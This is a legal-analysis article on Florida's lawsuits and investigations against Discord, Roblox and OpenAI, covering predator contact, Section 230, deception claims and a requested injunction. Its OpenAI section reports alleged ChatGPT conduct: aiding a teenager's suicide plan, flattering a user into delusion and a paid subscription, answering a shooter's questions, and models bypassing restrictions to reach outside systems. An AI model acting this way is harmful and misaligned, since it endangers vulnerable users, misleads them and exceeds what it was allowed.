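Florida's investigators say that predators often meet a child on one service and then suggest moving to another. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Discord over Child Safety Concerns* described contact that starts in Roblox or Fortnite and continues on Discord, a text, voice and video chat platform. Uthmeier also listed Instagram and Snapchat as starting points, according to FOX 13's *Florida launches investigation into Discord app claiming its where predators contact kids*. In the Roblox complaint, however, Snapchat is one of the services to which predators move the conversation.

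One likely reason predators move children from Roblox to Discord is that Roblox bans sending images. Someone who wants sexual pictures from a child has to get them elsewhere, and Discord is already popular with people who play games together.

Discord's default settings could then make private contact easy, according to the New Jersey Attorney General (2025), whose state sued the company a year and a half before Florida did. Anyone could send a child a friend request. By default, users could also exchange private messages with anyone in the same "server," Discord's name for a chat community, and some servers had more than a million members. An adult who had met a child in Roblox could therefore join a server for Roblox players and message the child directly. For years, Discord did not scan messages between a child and someone whose friend request the child had accepted, unless the child had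 chosen a stricter setting.

Each company can use this sequence to blame the other. Roblox can say that the abuse took place on Discord, and Discord can say that the predator found the child on Roblox. But both can be at fault if one made the introduction too easy and the other failed to provide the protection it advertised. According to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Sues Roblox and Discord*, Arkansas has sued the companies together, so that a single court can consider the whole sequence. Florida has sued them separately, so each can blame a company that isn't a party to its case.

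### The subpoena to Discord

Uthmeier announced the Discord investigation in Sarasota on March 18, 2026. The state asked about marketing and age checks, whether Discord had used influencers or bright colors to attract children, how many Florida children's accounts it had banned, and how its algorithms might affect children's mental health. The subpoena also covered internal reports of kidnapping and trafficking, according to Tampa Free Press' *Florida Puts Discord In The Crosshairs Over “Predator Pipeline” Concerns*.

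Discord replied that it cooperates with law enforcement, including in Florida, and that its reports had played "a material role in the prosecution of bad actors," according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

### How often Discord appears in exploitation cases

Uthmeier justified the investigation partly by how often Discord comes up in criminal cases. "Many of our criminal investigations into internet child predators lead to one place: Discord," he said in the state's announcement. At the press conference he went further, saying that "all roads lead to Discord." The announcement didn't include the number of investigations, the share involving Discord or a comparison with other apps, so readers can't use it to check either remark.

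The child-exploitation task force in the Osceola County Sheriff's Office counted more than 800 tips about Roblox between January 1 and early December 2025, ClickOrlando reported. That put Roblox among the ten companies the task force heard about most in Central Florida. Roblox said its chat-scanning system had led to 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in the first half of 2025, which it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports.

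The two figures almost certainly measure different things. At Roblox's rate, the system would have produced about 2,200 reports by early December. If the 800 tips were part of that total, a single task force in Florida would have received more than a third of those reports. The tips may include reports from parents and from Roblox's other safety systems, and several may concern the same incident. A tip also may not lead to an arrest.

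Counts like these show that predators use a platform and that the company or the police know something about it. They can help the state prove that a company knew of the danger when it told parents its service was safe. Comparing the danger of two platforms also requires knowing how many children use each. Suppose one app has 2 million child users and 200 cases, and another has 200,000 child users and 50 cases. The first has four times as many cases, but the risk per child is two and a half times as high on the second.

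Better detection can also make a company look worse, because a platform that scans messages and reports what it finds will produce more cases than one that does not. When a predator moves from Roblox to Discord, the police may record both apps, so the platforms' percentages can add up to more than 100%. The subpoena was a sensible way to get better figures, because the state asked for both the number of Florida children on Discord and the company's records of criminal cases. Even with those figures, the state would need similar data from other companies to support the claim that Discord is unusually dangerous.

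### The October complaint against Discord

Florida sued Discord the day after the Eleventh Circuit's ruling on HB 3. The state alleges negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, and criticizes the company's claims about child safety and its age verification, according to McConvey's *Florida Attorney General sues Discord, claims messaging site is ‘public nuisance’* (2026). It also accuses Discord of exposing children to predators and failing to enforce safety measures, according to Gay's *Florida sues Discord over child safety violations* (2026). Discord says it had 90 million daily users in 2025, according to WLRN.

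McConvey does not list HB 3 among the counts. That law covers only platforms whose algorithms use personal data to select content, so it may not apply to Discord, which people mostly use to talk in communities they have chosen to join. The state therefore has to rely on more general laws, and FDUTPA's maximum penalty per violation is much lower than HB 3's.

Discord's recent history with age checks could help the state's case. The company began introducing age verification in February 2026 and postponed it later that month. It said it needed to "expand verification options, increase vendor transparency, and publish detailed technical documentation," the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The reference to vendors suggests a concern about which outside companies would handle users' data, which is reasonable to resolve first. A delay is also not deceptive unless Discord misled people about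 its existing protections.

The plaintiff in a private suit against Discord and Meta alleges that Discord refused age checks to keep sign-up "frictionless," according to Stan (2026), in *Discord and Meta sued as products, not as publishers*. Florida makes much the same accusation against Roblox. Internal records of how many new users Discord and Roblox each expected to lose by checking ages would be important evidence in both cases.

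By late May 2026, the states suing Discord included New Jersey, Indiana, Nevada and Texas (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Nevada alleges that Discord does not enforce its own minimum age and that banned users can open new accounts (Nevada Attorney General, *Attorney General Ford Sues Online Platform Discord*). Texas wants a court to make Discord verify users' ages and set every safety option to maximum protection by default (PPC Land, 2026). Discord said the Texas suit "does not reflect the platform we have built" (LegalReader, *Texas Files Lawsuit Against Discord, Accuses Platform of Enabling Predators*, 2026).

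### What New Jersey says Discord promised

New Jersey sued in April 2025 and has published the most detailed account of how Discord allegedly misled parents. Its main example is a feature called Safe Direct Messaging, which Discord offered from March 2017 to April 2023. Users could choose among these settings:

- "Keep me safe" scanned private messages from everyone.
- "My friends are nice" scanned messages from everyone except friends.
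- "Do not scan" left all messages unscanned.

For most of that period, "My friends are nice" was the default. Discord told users that under the first two settings it would "automatically scan and delete" messages containing explicit media. New Jersey alleges that the company knew it was missing some of this material.

This is a strong kind of deception claim because the statement describes a specific function, and experts can test whether it worked. Discord can argue that reasonable people do not expect any filter to be perfect. The outcome may depend on how often the filter failed, since a parent might forgive one failure in a thousand but not one in two. New Jersey's public summary gives no failure rate, and the state filed part of its complaint under seal.

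The default setting is a weaker example of deception because its description said plainly that Discord did not scan messages from friends. A parent who never opened the settings menu would have missed both that disclosure and the promise. New Jersey has a better argument that the default was poorly designed, since a stranger could become a "friend" as soon as a child clicked to accept.

New Jersey also says that Discord bans children under 13 but asks new users only for a birth date. A minimum age in the terms of service is a rule for users, and parents may not read it as a guarantee that younger children are kept out. The claim is stronger if Discord told parents that it actively enforced the rule but did little to enforce it.

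Florida could face a timing problem if it relied on the same feature. Under FDUTPA's four-year limit, an October 2026 complaint generally reaches back to October 2022, which would cover only about the last six months of Safe Direct Messaging.

New Jersey's case has moved slowly. Discord moved it to federal court, and Judge Jamel Semper sent it back to state court on April 22, 2026, a year after the state sued. MLex's *US judge remands New Jersey lawsuit against Discord back to state court* (2026) reports that Semper gave more weight to the state's sovereign interest in enforcing its own laws than to the complaint's mention of a federal children's privacy law. No decision on how Section 230 applies to the case had emerged by early December.

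New Jersey state judge Lisa Adubato considered the question in a suit against TikTok. "Here, the harm arises from TikTok's design, not by what users view," she wrote in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Can’t Shed New Jersey ‘Addictive Features’ Lawsuit* (2025). Discord would have a better reply to that reasoning than TikTok did, since a predator's message is harmful because of what the predator writes, while an endless feed may keep a child awake whatever it contains.

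### Section 230 and crimes by users

The Florida Supreme Court's decision in a similar case, *Doe v. America Online* (2001), favors the companies. A mother sued the internet provider AOL after a man used its chat rooms to market sexual images of her 11-year-old son. She alleged that AOL had received complaints about the man and had not stopped him. The court held, four to three, that Section 230 barred her negligence claim. That precedent binds Florida's trial courts and is a serious problem for the negligence count against Discord. The state's best response is that it is suing over Discord's design and age checks, whereas the mother wanted AOL to police a particular user.

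Discord won on a broader set of claims in an Ohio federal court on April 20, 2026. A woman alleged that the platform had allowed a known sex offender to abuse her when she was a minor, according to *Section 230 Blocks Woman's Discord Suit Over Sexual Abuse* (Curley, 2026). She faulted Discord for not screening users, having weak parental controls and letting adults message teenagers. The court dismissed all her claims, reasoning that each proposed remedy would change how Discord publishes, screens or blocks users' messages and profiles.

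Three weeks later, the Iowa court reached a different result in that state's suit against Roblox. It asked whether the company could fix each alleged problem without changing what users publish. It dismissed the claims about content moderation because the only solution was more moderation. It let the claims about age checks and parental controls proceed because Roblox might be able to improve those without changing users' posts.

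| Alleged fault | Iowa's suit against Roblox | Private suit against Discord in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Too little moderation | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Poor age or identity checks | May continue | Dismissed |
| Weak parental controls | May continue | Dismissed |
| Adults can message children | May continue | Dismissed |
| Failure to warn of danger | May continue | Dismissed |
| General assurances of safety | Not enough alone | Dismissed |
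| Specific false promises | May continue | No such promise at issue |

The Iowa court ruled at an early stage, when it had to assume the state's allegations were true. Roblox can raise Section 230 again once there is evidence. Neither ruling binds a Florida court, and judges elsewhere are divided. In *Section 230 Helps Discord Defeat “Defective Design” Claims Regarding Sexual Predation*, Goldman (2026) agreed with the Ohio court but said there was now "enough precedent on both sides of every issue to vex everyone." He noted that appeals courts had largely rejected attempts to get around Section 230 by describing a platform as a badly designed product.

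The Iowa court's approach makes good sense for age checks, because Roblox can ask for identification without reading any messages. It is harder to apply to messages between adults and children. A rule that stops an adult from writing to a 12-year-old does not depend on what the adult says, which helps the state. But it does require the platform to block a communication from one user to another, and deciding which communications to carry is close to the core of what a publisher does.

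### Promises that are specific enough

Section 230 is a weaker defense to Florida's claims about the companies' own statements, but courts distinguish between a promise and an aspiration. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a 15-year-old boy had claimed to be 18 on Grindr, a dating app for adults, and four men he met there sexually assaulted him. Grindr had said it aimed to create "a safe and secure environment for its users." The Ninth Circuit treated that statement as a description of Grindr's moderation policy, which Section 230 protected.

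Roblox relied on the Grindr decision in Iowa. The court agreed that some of Roblox's statements were as vague as those in the Grindr case, but found others specific enough to support a claim. Roblox had said that a trained team "with thousands of members" protected users and that it conducted a "safety review of every uploaded image, audio, and video file." A court can check those statements against the size of the team and how the review process works.

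The Iowa court also let the state pursue its claim that Roblox had understated violent and sexual content to get lower age ratings from app stores. Florida makes a similar claim against Snap and TikTok, so the ruling gives it some support in those cases too.

In March 2026, Judge Sherine Thomas let Texas proceed with a false-statement claim against Roblox. The state had accused the company of falsely telling parents that a robust team of moderators removes harmful material immediately after a complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Must Face False Statement Claim in Texas Trafficking Suit* (2026). Florida similarly alleges that Roblox advertised strong safety measures while its moderators could not keep up.

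To benefit from these rulings, Florida needs to identify specific statements and prove they were false. Calling Roblox a site "for kids and teens" probably would not be enough, since the phrase describes the audience more than the level of protection. The Ohio court also noted that Discord publishes transparency reports acknowledging that its moderation is imperfect. Discord can use those reports to argue it hid nothing, though parents are much more likely to see an advertisement or a settings page.

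Another advantage of a deception claim is that Florida would not have to show that a particular falsehood led to a particular assault. The state's unfairness claim against Roblox requires a substantial injury, so the criminal cases matter more to that claim. Roblox could respond that the offenders caused those injuries and that some of them did so on other apps.

### The nuisance count against Discord

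The public nuisance count may be the weakest part of the Discord suit. Thomas dismissed a nuisance claim in the Texas case, which accused Roblox of facilitating grooming and trafficking. Texas has its own nuisance law, so a Florida judge could decide differently. But Florida would still have to show that Discord interfered with a right the whole community shares, whereas sexual abuse violates the rights of an individual child.

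The state could argue that predators on Discord make the internet less safe for all children and use up police time. Discord would probably reply that this blames it for what its users say to one another, and that the same argument would make a telephone company liable for threatening calls. The state could answer that comparison better if it could show that Discord learned how predators used defaults that helped adult strangers reach children, and deliberately kept those defaults.

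## The suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On June 1, 2026, Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the circuit court for Highlands County. Florida was the first state to sue the company, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. The suit alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT knowing it was dangerous and told families it was safe. Unlike the social media cases, where users write most of the material that the state objects to, this suit concerns material written by OpenAI's own software.

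The state called OpenAI's arguments for federal jurisdiction "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The suit then returned from Judge Aileen Cannon's federal court to Highlands County in September.

### The ten counts

| Count | Claim | Main allegation |
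|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices (FDUTPA) | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate testing, warnings or age checks |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices (FDUTPA) | Users had to accept take-it-or-leave-it terms for a product they could not properly understand |
| 3 | Deceptive practices (FDUTPA) | OpenAI gave false assurances about safety, accuracy, testing and ChatGPT's human qualities |
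| 4 | Unfair practices (FDUTPA) | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
| 5 and 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI was careless, or reckless, in designing and selling ChatGPT |
| 7 and 8 | Strict liability | ChatGPT has a defective design and lacks adequate warnings |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
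| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT harms public health and safety |

Altman is a defendant on every count except the ninth. The state wants civil penalties, triple and punitive damages, and permanent limits on how OpenAI collects children's data and describes ChatGPT's risks. The Decoder reported that Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions. At $10,000 per willful violation, a $1 billion penalty would require 100,000 violations. The Florida Attorney General's Office says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. The state could therefore reach 100,000 violations only if a court counted adults' accounts or individual conversations.

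The second count looks weak. As the state acknowledges, Florida courts find unconscionability only when a person had no meaningful choice and the contract's terms were unreasonable. The state's examples of unreasonable terms are misleading safety claims and missing safety features, neither of which is a contract term.

In counts 5 to 9, Florida seeks damages under ordinary injury and fraud law. The parties may dispute whose losses the state can recover. Florida alleges that OpenAI owed a duty to the state and harmed "the State of Florida and its citizens." OpenAI could argue that the claim over a teenager's death belongs to the teenager's family, and that the state must prove its own losses.

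### Self-harm, violence and dependence

The most serious allegations concern suicide. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to his parents' lawsuit, which Florida quotes, the chatbot helped him plan his death, wrote a note for him and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed. If the chat records confirm this, OpenAI will find it very hard to argue that ChatGPT only supplied information.

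Florida also links ChatGPT to killings in Maine, British Columbia and elsewhere, and to two cases in Florida: the shooting at Florida State University and the deaths of two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026. Most of the people in the state's examples lived outside Florida. Their cases can help show what OpenAI knew about the danger, but the state still has to prove harm to Floridians.

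Some of the research behind the suit concerns chatbots in general. Florida cites the psychiatrist Andrew Clark's finding that chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month "90% of the time," meaning nine of the ten bots he tested. The state does not say how ChatGPT answered. A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is more relevant because it used only ChatGPT. Researchers posing as teenagers found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning, then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury.

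The state says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and prolong conversations because longer conversations produce training data and sell subscriptions. Its most detailed example is Allan Brooks, who never finished high school and over several weeks came to believe that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop it, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the chats and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

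Brooks's case shows how badly such a conversation can go, but the broader evidence on dependence is less certain. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialized less. The participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The state cites another MIT study as evidence of cognitive decline, but that study measured the brain activity of only 54 people while they wrote essays, which is weak support for claiming that ChatGPT has damaged the minds of Floridians.

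### Mistakes and safety claims

OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and the company's social media posts promote ChatGPT for managing health care. Altman has described one version as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." The state objects that these advertisements never mention that ChatGPT makes things up.

ChatGPT makes mistakes. Florida cites a study led by European public broadcasters in which four AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of their answers overall. ChatGPT's rate was 36%. Florida also cites a medical study in which people who consulted chatbots identified illnesses no better than people who did not. That result contradicts the idea of an expert in your pocket, but it does not show that using ChatGPT made people worse off.

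OpenAI's best defense is that ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. Such warnings helped the company defeat a defamation suit in Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in 2025. But parents would not learn from a general warning about errors that ChatGPT might encourage self-harm. The state has a stronger claim over the advertisement "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default," in which OpenAI gives a specific assurance to the families most likely to care about it.

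### Children's data

The state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check ages, and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if a family links the parent's and child's accounts. Even then, OpenAI alerts the parent only in limited situations. The company can dispute part of the state's allegations, because it announced in January 2026 that it would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT.

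The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, applies to a general service such as ChatGPT only when the company has "actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child." Florida infers that knowledge largely from public reports that children use ChatGPT. A court could reasonably want more evidence, such as conversations in which a child stated their age and OpenAI kept the data anyway. Florida also argues that children can enter false birth dates, but this may help OpenAI, because a false date makes it harder to prove that the company knew the user was a child.

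### Altman's personal liability

Running a company does not by itself make a chief executive liable for its wrongdoing. In *White v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2005), a Florida appeals court held that a manager is liable only if personally at fault, and that general responsibility for the business is not enough. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), another Florida appeals court required direct participation in the improper conduct for personal liability under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

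The federal cases that guide Florida courts on FDUTPA are somewhat more favorable to the state. In *FTC v. Gem Merchandising* (1996), the Eleventh Circuit said a court could issue an order against an executive who took part in deception or had the authority to control it. To make the executive pay consumers back, the government also had to show that he had some knowledge of the deception.

Florida should have little trouble showing that Altman had authority over ChatGPT. It alleges that he personally chose which features to release and promoted the product as safe. Its best evidence of personal fault concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The state says OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a rival model, moved its own launch to the day before and cut months of safety testing to one week. It also says Altman personally overruled employees who asked for more time.

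The state must then connect that decision to particular injuries. It says Raine, Brooks and three others used GPT-4o, but does not list the accused Florida State gunman among them. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." OpenAI was describing an update it released on April 25, 2025, two weeks after Raine died. Florida will need evidence that better testing in 2024 would have revealed the behavior that harmed Raine and the others.

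Much of the material about Altman is less relevant. The state describes employees' attempts to remove him from Loopt, his first company, and colleagues' complaints about him at the investment firm Y Combinator. Florida's evidence rules generally bar using a person's past behavior to prove that he acted the same way again. The testimony of former OpenAI board members and executives is more useful because some of it concerns safety. In December 2022, for example, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 that it had not approved.

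Altman may also argue that a Florida court has no power over him because he lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court refused to let a woman sue a Texas-based chief executive in Florida over security at his company's stores there, because he had acted only on the company's behalf and outside the state. That protection does not cover fraud or other intentional misconduct. The state nevertheless left Altman out of its fraud count, though it accuses him of deliberate deception under FDUTPA.

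Under Florida's court rules, an injunction against a company also binds its officers once they have notice of it, so the state can control what OpenAI does without suing Altman. Suing him mainly adds the possibility that he will have to pay penalties himself.

### The criminal investigation

The state's criminal investigation of OpenAI is separate from the lawsuit and began before it. On April 9, 2026, Uthmeier announced a general inquiry into OpenAI (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). The inquiry covered the Florida State shooting, harm to children and the risk that foreign adversaries could obtain OpenAI's technology (Digital Policy Alert, *Florida Attorney General opened an investigation into OpenAI over alleged harms*, 2026). On April 21, he announced that the Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened the criminal investigation.

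The shooting took place on April 17, 2025, on the university's Tallahassee campus. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with killing two people and injuring six. After reviewing Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, Uthmeier alleged that the chatbot had given specific tactical advice on weapons, timing and location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

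The civil complaint gives more detail, most of it from a lawsuit by a victim's widow. Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT how many deaths would bring national attention, when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the attack, how his handgun worked. ChatGPT answered each question. Many people might innocently ask when a student union is busy, and could find out from a search engine. The case against OpenAI depends on the combination of questions, and on whether its systems detected the pattern or should have. The complete chat logs would show how much time passed between the questions and whether ChatGPT ever tried to discourage him.

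In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally guilty of it, but prosecutors ordinarily have to show that the helper intended the crime to happen. Because ChatGPT is not a person, they would need to show that OpenAI's employees had that intent, and those employees probably knew nothing about Ikner before the shooting.

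*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows the importance of intent. In that case, a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI would not concede such intent, and no public evidence suggests it. Poor safeguards might make the company negligent, but negligence alone would not make it an accomplice to murder.

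Prosecutors seem to want to know who at OpenAI was responsible for handling threats. Their subpoena demands the company's policies from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. It also covers organizational charts from three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT. These records could also help the civil case if the state is allowed to use them there.

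Uthmeier's office said on June 1 that the investigation was continuing, and no charges against OpenAI or Altman had emerged by early December 2026.

### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230 gives OpenAI much less protection than it gives Snap or Discord, because OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies. The statute treats anyone who helped create or develop information as a provider of it.

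OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT builds its answers from other people's writing and the user's own prompt. That argument has some force when ChatGPT quotes a web page, since a search engine does much the same, but very little when ChatGPT writes a suicide note for someone. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court oral argument that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or arranging what others have written and so falls outside Section 230.

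The difference matters especially for the design claims. The Ohio suit against Discord failed because the remedies would have affected users' messages. If a Florida court ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT stop encouraging self-harm, the order would change only the output of OpenAI's own product.

### Speech or product

The First Amendment is probably a better defense for OpenAI. Books, films and video games are protected speech even when violent, and adults have a right to receive information as well as express it. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's answers reflect choices its employees made in training the model, and that users have a right to read them. The state can reply that nobody at OpenAI chose the words in any particular conversation, so there is no speaker whose message the Constitution protects.

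In a similar case, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its characters for months, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling, which does not bind the Highlands County court.

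Whether ChatGPT is a "product" matters because strict liability, which can make the maker of a defective product liable even if it was not careless, applies only to products. The state simply asserts that ChatGPT is one. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Cardozo v. True* (1977), a Florida appeals court held that a bookseller was not liable to a woman who fell ill after tasting a raw plant that a cookbook told her to cook, because the bookseller did not guarantee the recipes. OpenAI could argue that bad advice from a chatbot is like a bad recipe.

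Conway drew a sensible line in the Garcia case. She let the product claims proceed where they concerned how the app worked, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. If a Florida judge took that approach, the state would have its best chance with these features of ChatGPT:

- the lack of reliable age checks;
- the memory feature, which uses past conversations to personalize replies and was on by default;
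- the habit of suggesting further topics, which prolongs conversations.

Claims about particular answers would be more vulnerable. ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users falls between the two, because OpenAI created it through training but users experience it only through ChatGPT's answers.

If ChatGPT counts as a product, Florida law helps the state. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court held that a product can be defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and that the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a safer design was available. Few parents would expect a chatbot used for homework to assist with a suicide. The state also argues that ChatGPT's risks outweigh its benefits. This argument is less persuasive because the state counts human extinction among the risks, a possibility that Altman has discussed but that has not yet caused any injury in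 Florida.

The deception claims under FDUTPA partly avoid this dispute because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, whether it promotes a product, a service or a source of information.

### The September request for an injunction

On September 28, 2026, less than three weeks after news of the case's return to state court, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. As Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reported, the state wants the court to:

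- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards;
- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT;
- stop the company from collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent;
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy;
- limit ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person;
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

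The first two requests go well beyond the June complaint, which did not ask for a ban on minors or a halt to development. Florida courts generally cannot grant relief that a party's pleadings do not seek. The state can point out that its complaint accused OpenAI of designing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing and asked the court to stop the unlawful practices it described. A judge might accept that as a basis for requiring tests, but it is much less clear that the complaint gave OpenAI notice of a possible halt to all new models.

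To show the danger, the state cites security incidents in which OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions or gained access to other organizations' systems. Those incidents may be good reasons to regulate AI development, but few of them resemble the consumer injuries in the complaint, such as parents being misled about ChatGPT's safety for teenagers.

The state also relies on OpenAI's calls for restraint. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," it wrote in the motion, and Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it could add safeguards, Walker and Lotz reported. This shows that a pause is possible, but it also weakens the claim that only an immediate court order can prevent harm. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted policies that apply to the entire industry, "not just one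 company," and supporting such policies is different from agreeing to a court order against OpenAI alone.

The request to exclude minors is more clearly connected to the complaint, but it is much broader than HB 3, which allows for parental consent and does not restrict older teenagers. As reported, the request would keep a 17-year-old from using ChatGPT for chemistry homework. The Eleventh Circuit approved HB 3 partly because children could still use platforms without addictive features, so its reasoning offers limited support for a complete ban. OpenAI could propose a restricted version for teenagers instead.

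The limit on first-person language would be hard to defend if the court treats ChatGPT's output as speech, since it regulates the words themselves. The state argues that the words are deceptive because they imply feelings and a mind. Most adults know they are typing to a machine, but younger children may not. When Brooks asked, ChatGPT also reportedly assured him that it was not role-playing. An order against false claims of sentience or affection would address the real problem and still let ChatGPT write sentences like "I found three recipes."

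### Whether a Florida court can halt development elsewhere

OpenAI has its main office in San Francisco and doesn't need to train its models in Florida, but those facts alone don't prevent a Florida judge from issuing an order against it. An injunction binds the defendant personally, so a court with power over a company can punish it for disobeying in another state. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), the US Supreme Court recognized that federal courts have this power.

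But the judge would also have to find that Florida law governs the conduct. FDUTPA covers "trade or commerce," which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing a good or service. Training a model that nobody can yet use does not easily fit that definition. The state could rely on its power to prevent likely violations and argue that OpenAI trains models to sell them. It could also argue that OpenAI by default uses Floridians' conversations to improve its models. The second argument might support an order to stop using those conversations, but OpenAI could obey such an order and continue training.

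The Constitution also limits how far one state can control business in others. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court said that a state may not punish a company in order to change conduct that is lawful elsewhere. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), it upheld California's rules on how farmers must raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. Under that decision, Florida has a reasonable case for requiring independent tests of any model that OpenAI offers to Floridians. OpenAI might then test all its models or withhold new ones from Florida. Forbidding the company to develop a model at all would be much harder to justify.

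OpenAI can also cite *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), in which Miami-Dade County asked a court to make gun companies redesign their products. A Florida appeals court refused, saying that judges may not enact regulations "in the guise of injunctive relief." Uthmeier has more authority than the county did, because FDUTPA expressly lets the attorney general seek injunctions. But the statute sets no standards for testing AI models, so a judge would have to invent them.

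The phrase "independent safeguards" also creates a practical problem, because Florida's rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. OpenAI would need to know who could approve a safeguard, what tests a model had to pass and whether a small research model counted. A judge sympathetic to the state might find it easier to appoint an outside expert to review models before their release in Florida.

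The federal government could eventually remove the question from state courts. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws (Rinkerman, 2026). The recommendation has no legal effect on this case, and even if Congress did override AI-specific state laws, a general consumer-protection law might still apply.

Digital Policy Alert (2026) listed no step in the case after the September motion and described the case as still under deliberation. By early December 2026, no hearing date, written opposition from OpenAI or ruling had emerged.

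### The suit by eight other attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.

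These allegations overlap heavily with Florida's but focus more narrowly on what OpenAI told the public and what ChatGPT said to users. Florida adds disputed claims about cognitive decline, a long account of Altman's career and a request to control the development of future models. A case about specific safety claims should be easier to prove, and it does not require a judge to decide how a company in California may train AI.

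OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. That phrase could become evidence, since the states can compare it with OpenAI's records on how well the protections work. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. If chat logs and internal safety reviews become public in any of these cases, they could help Florida, which has so far taken many of its most serious examples from families' lawsuits and news reports.

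## The new laws the attorney general has asked for

Uthmeier has also asked the legislature for new laws. On September 8, 2026, he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. He made the proposal just after Labor Day, as campaigns intensified and Florida leaders increased their efforts against technology companies, according to the *Florida Government Weekly Roundup* (2026). On October 22, 12 days before his own election, he proposed limits on how 14- to 17-year-olds use social media. No bill or sponsor for either proposal had emerged by early December.

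### Criminal penalties for chatbot companies

The September proposal would make companies criminally liable when AI products that they own, control or distribute take part in crimes, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). It targets companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment or safety settings. They could face fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reported that a court could also suspend a convicted company's business.

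Read literally, "distribute" covers Apple and Google, whose app stores offer ChatGPT, and perhaps a bank whose customer-service chatbot runs on OpenAI's model. Uthmeier said the law might also cover social media companies that use AI in ways that lead to crimes.

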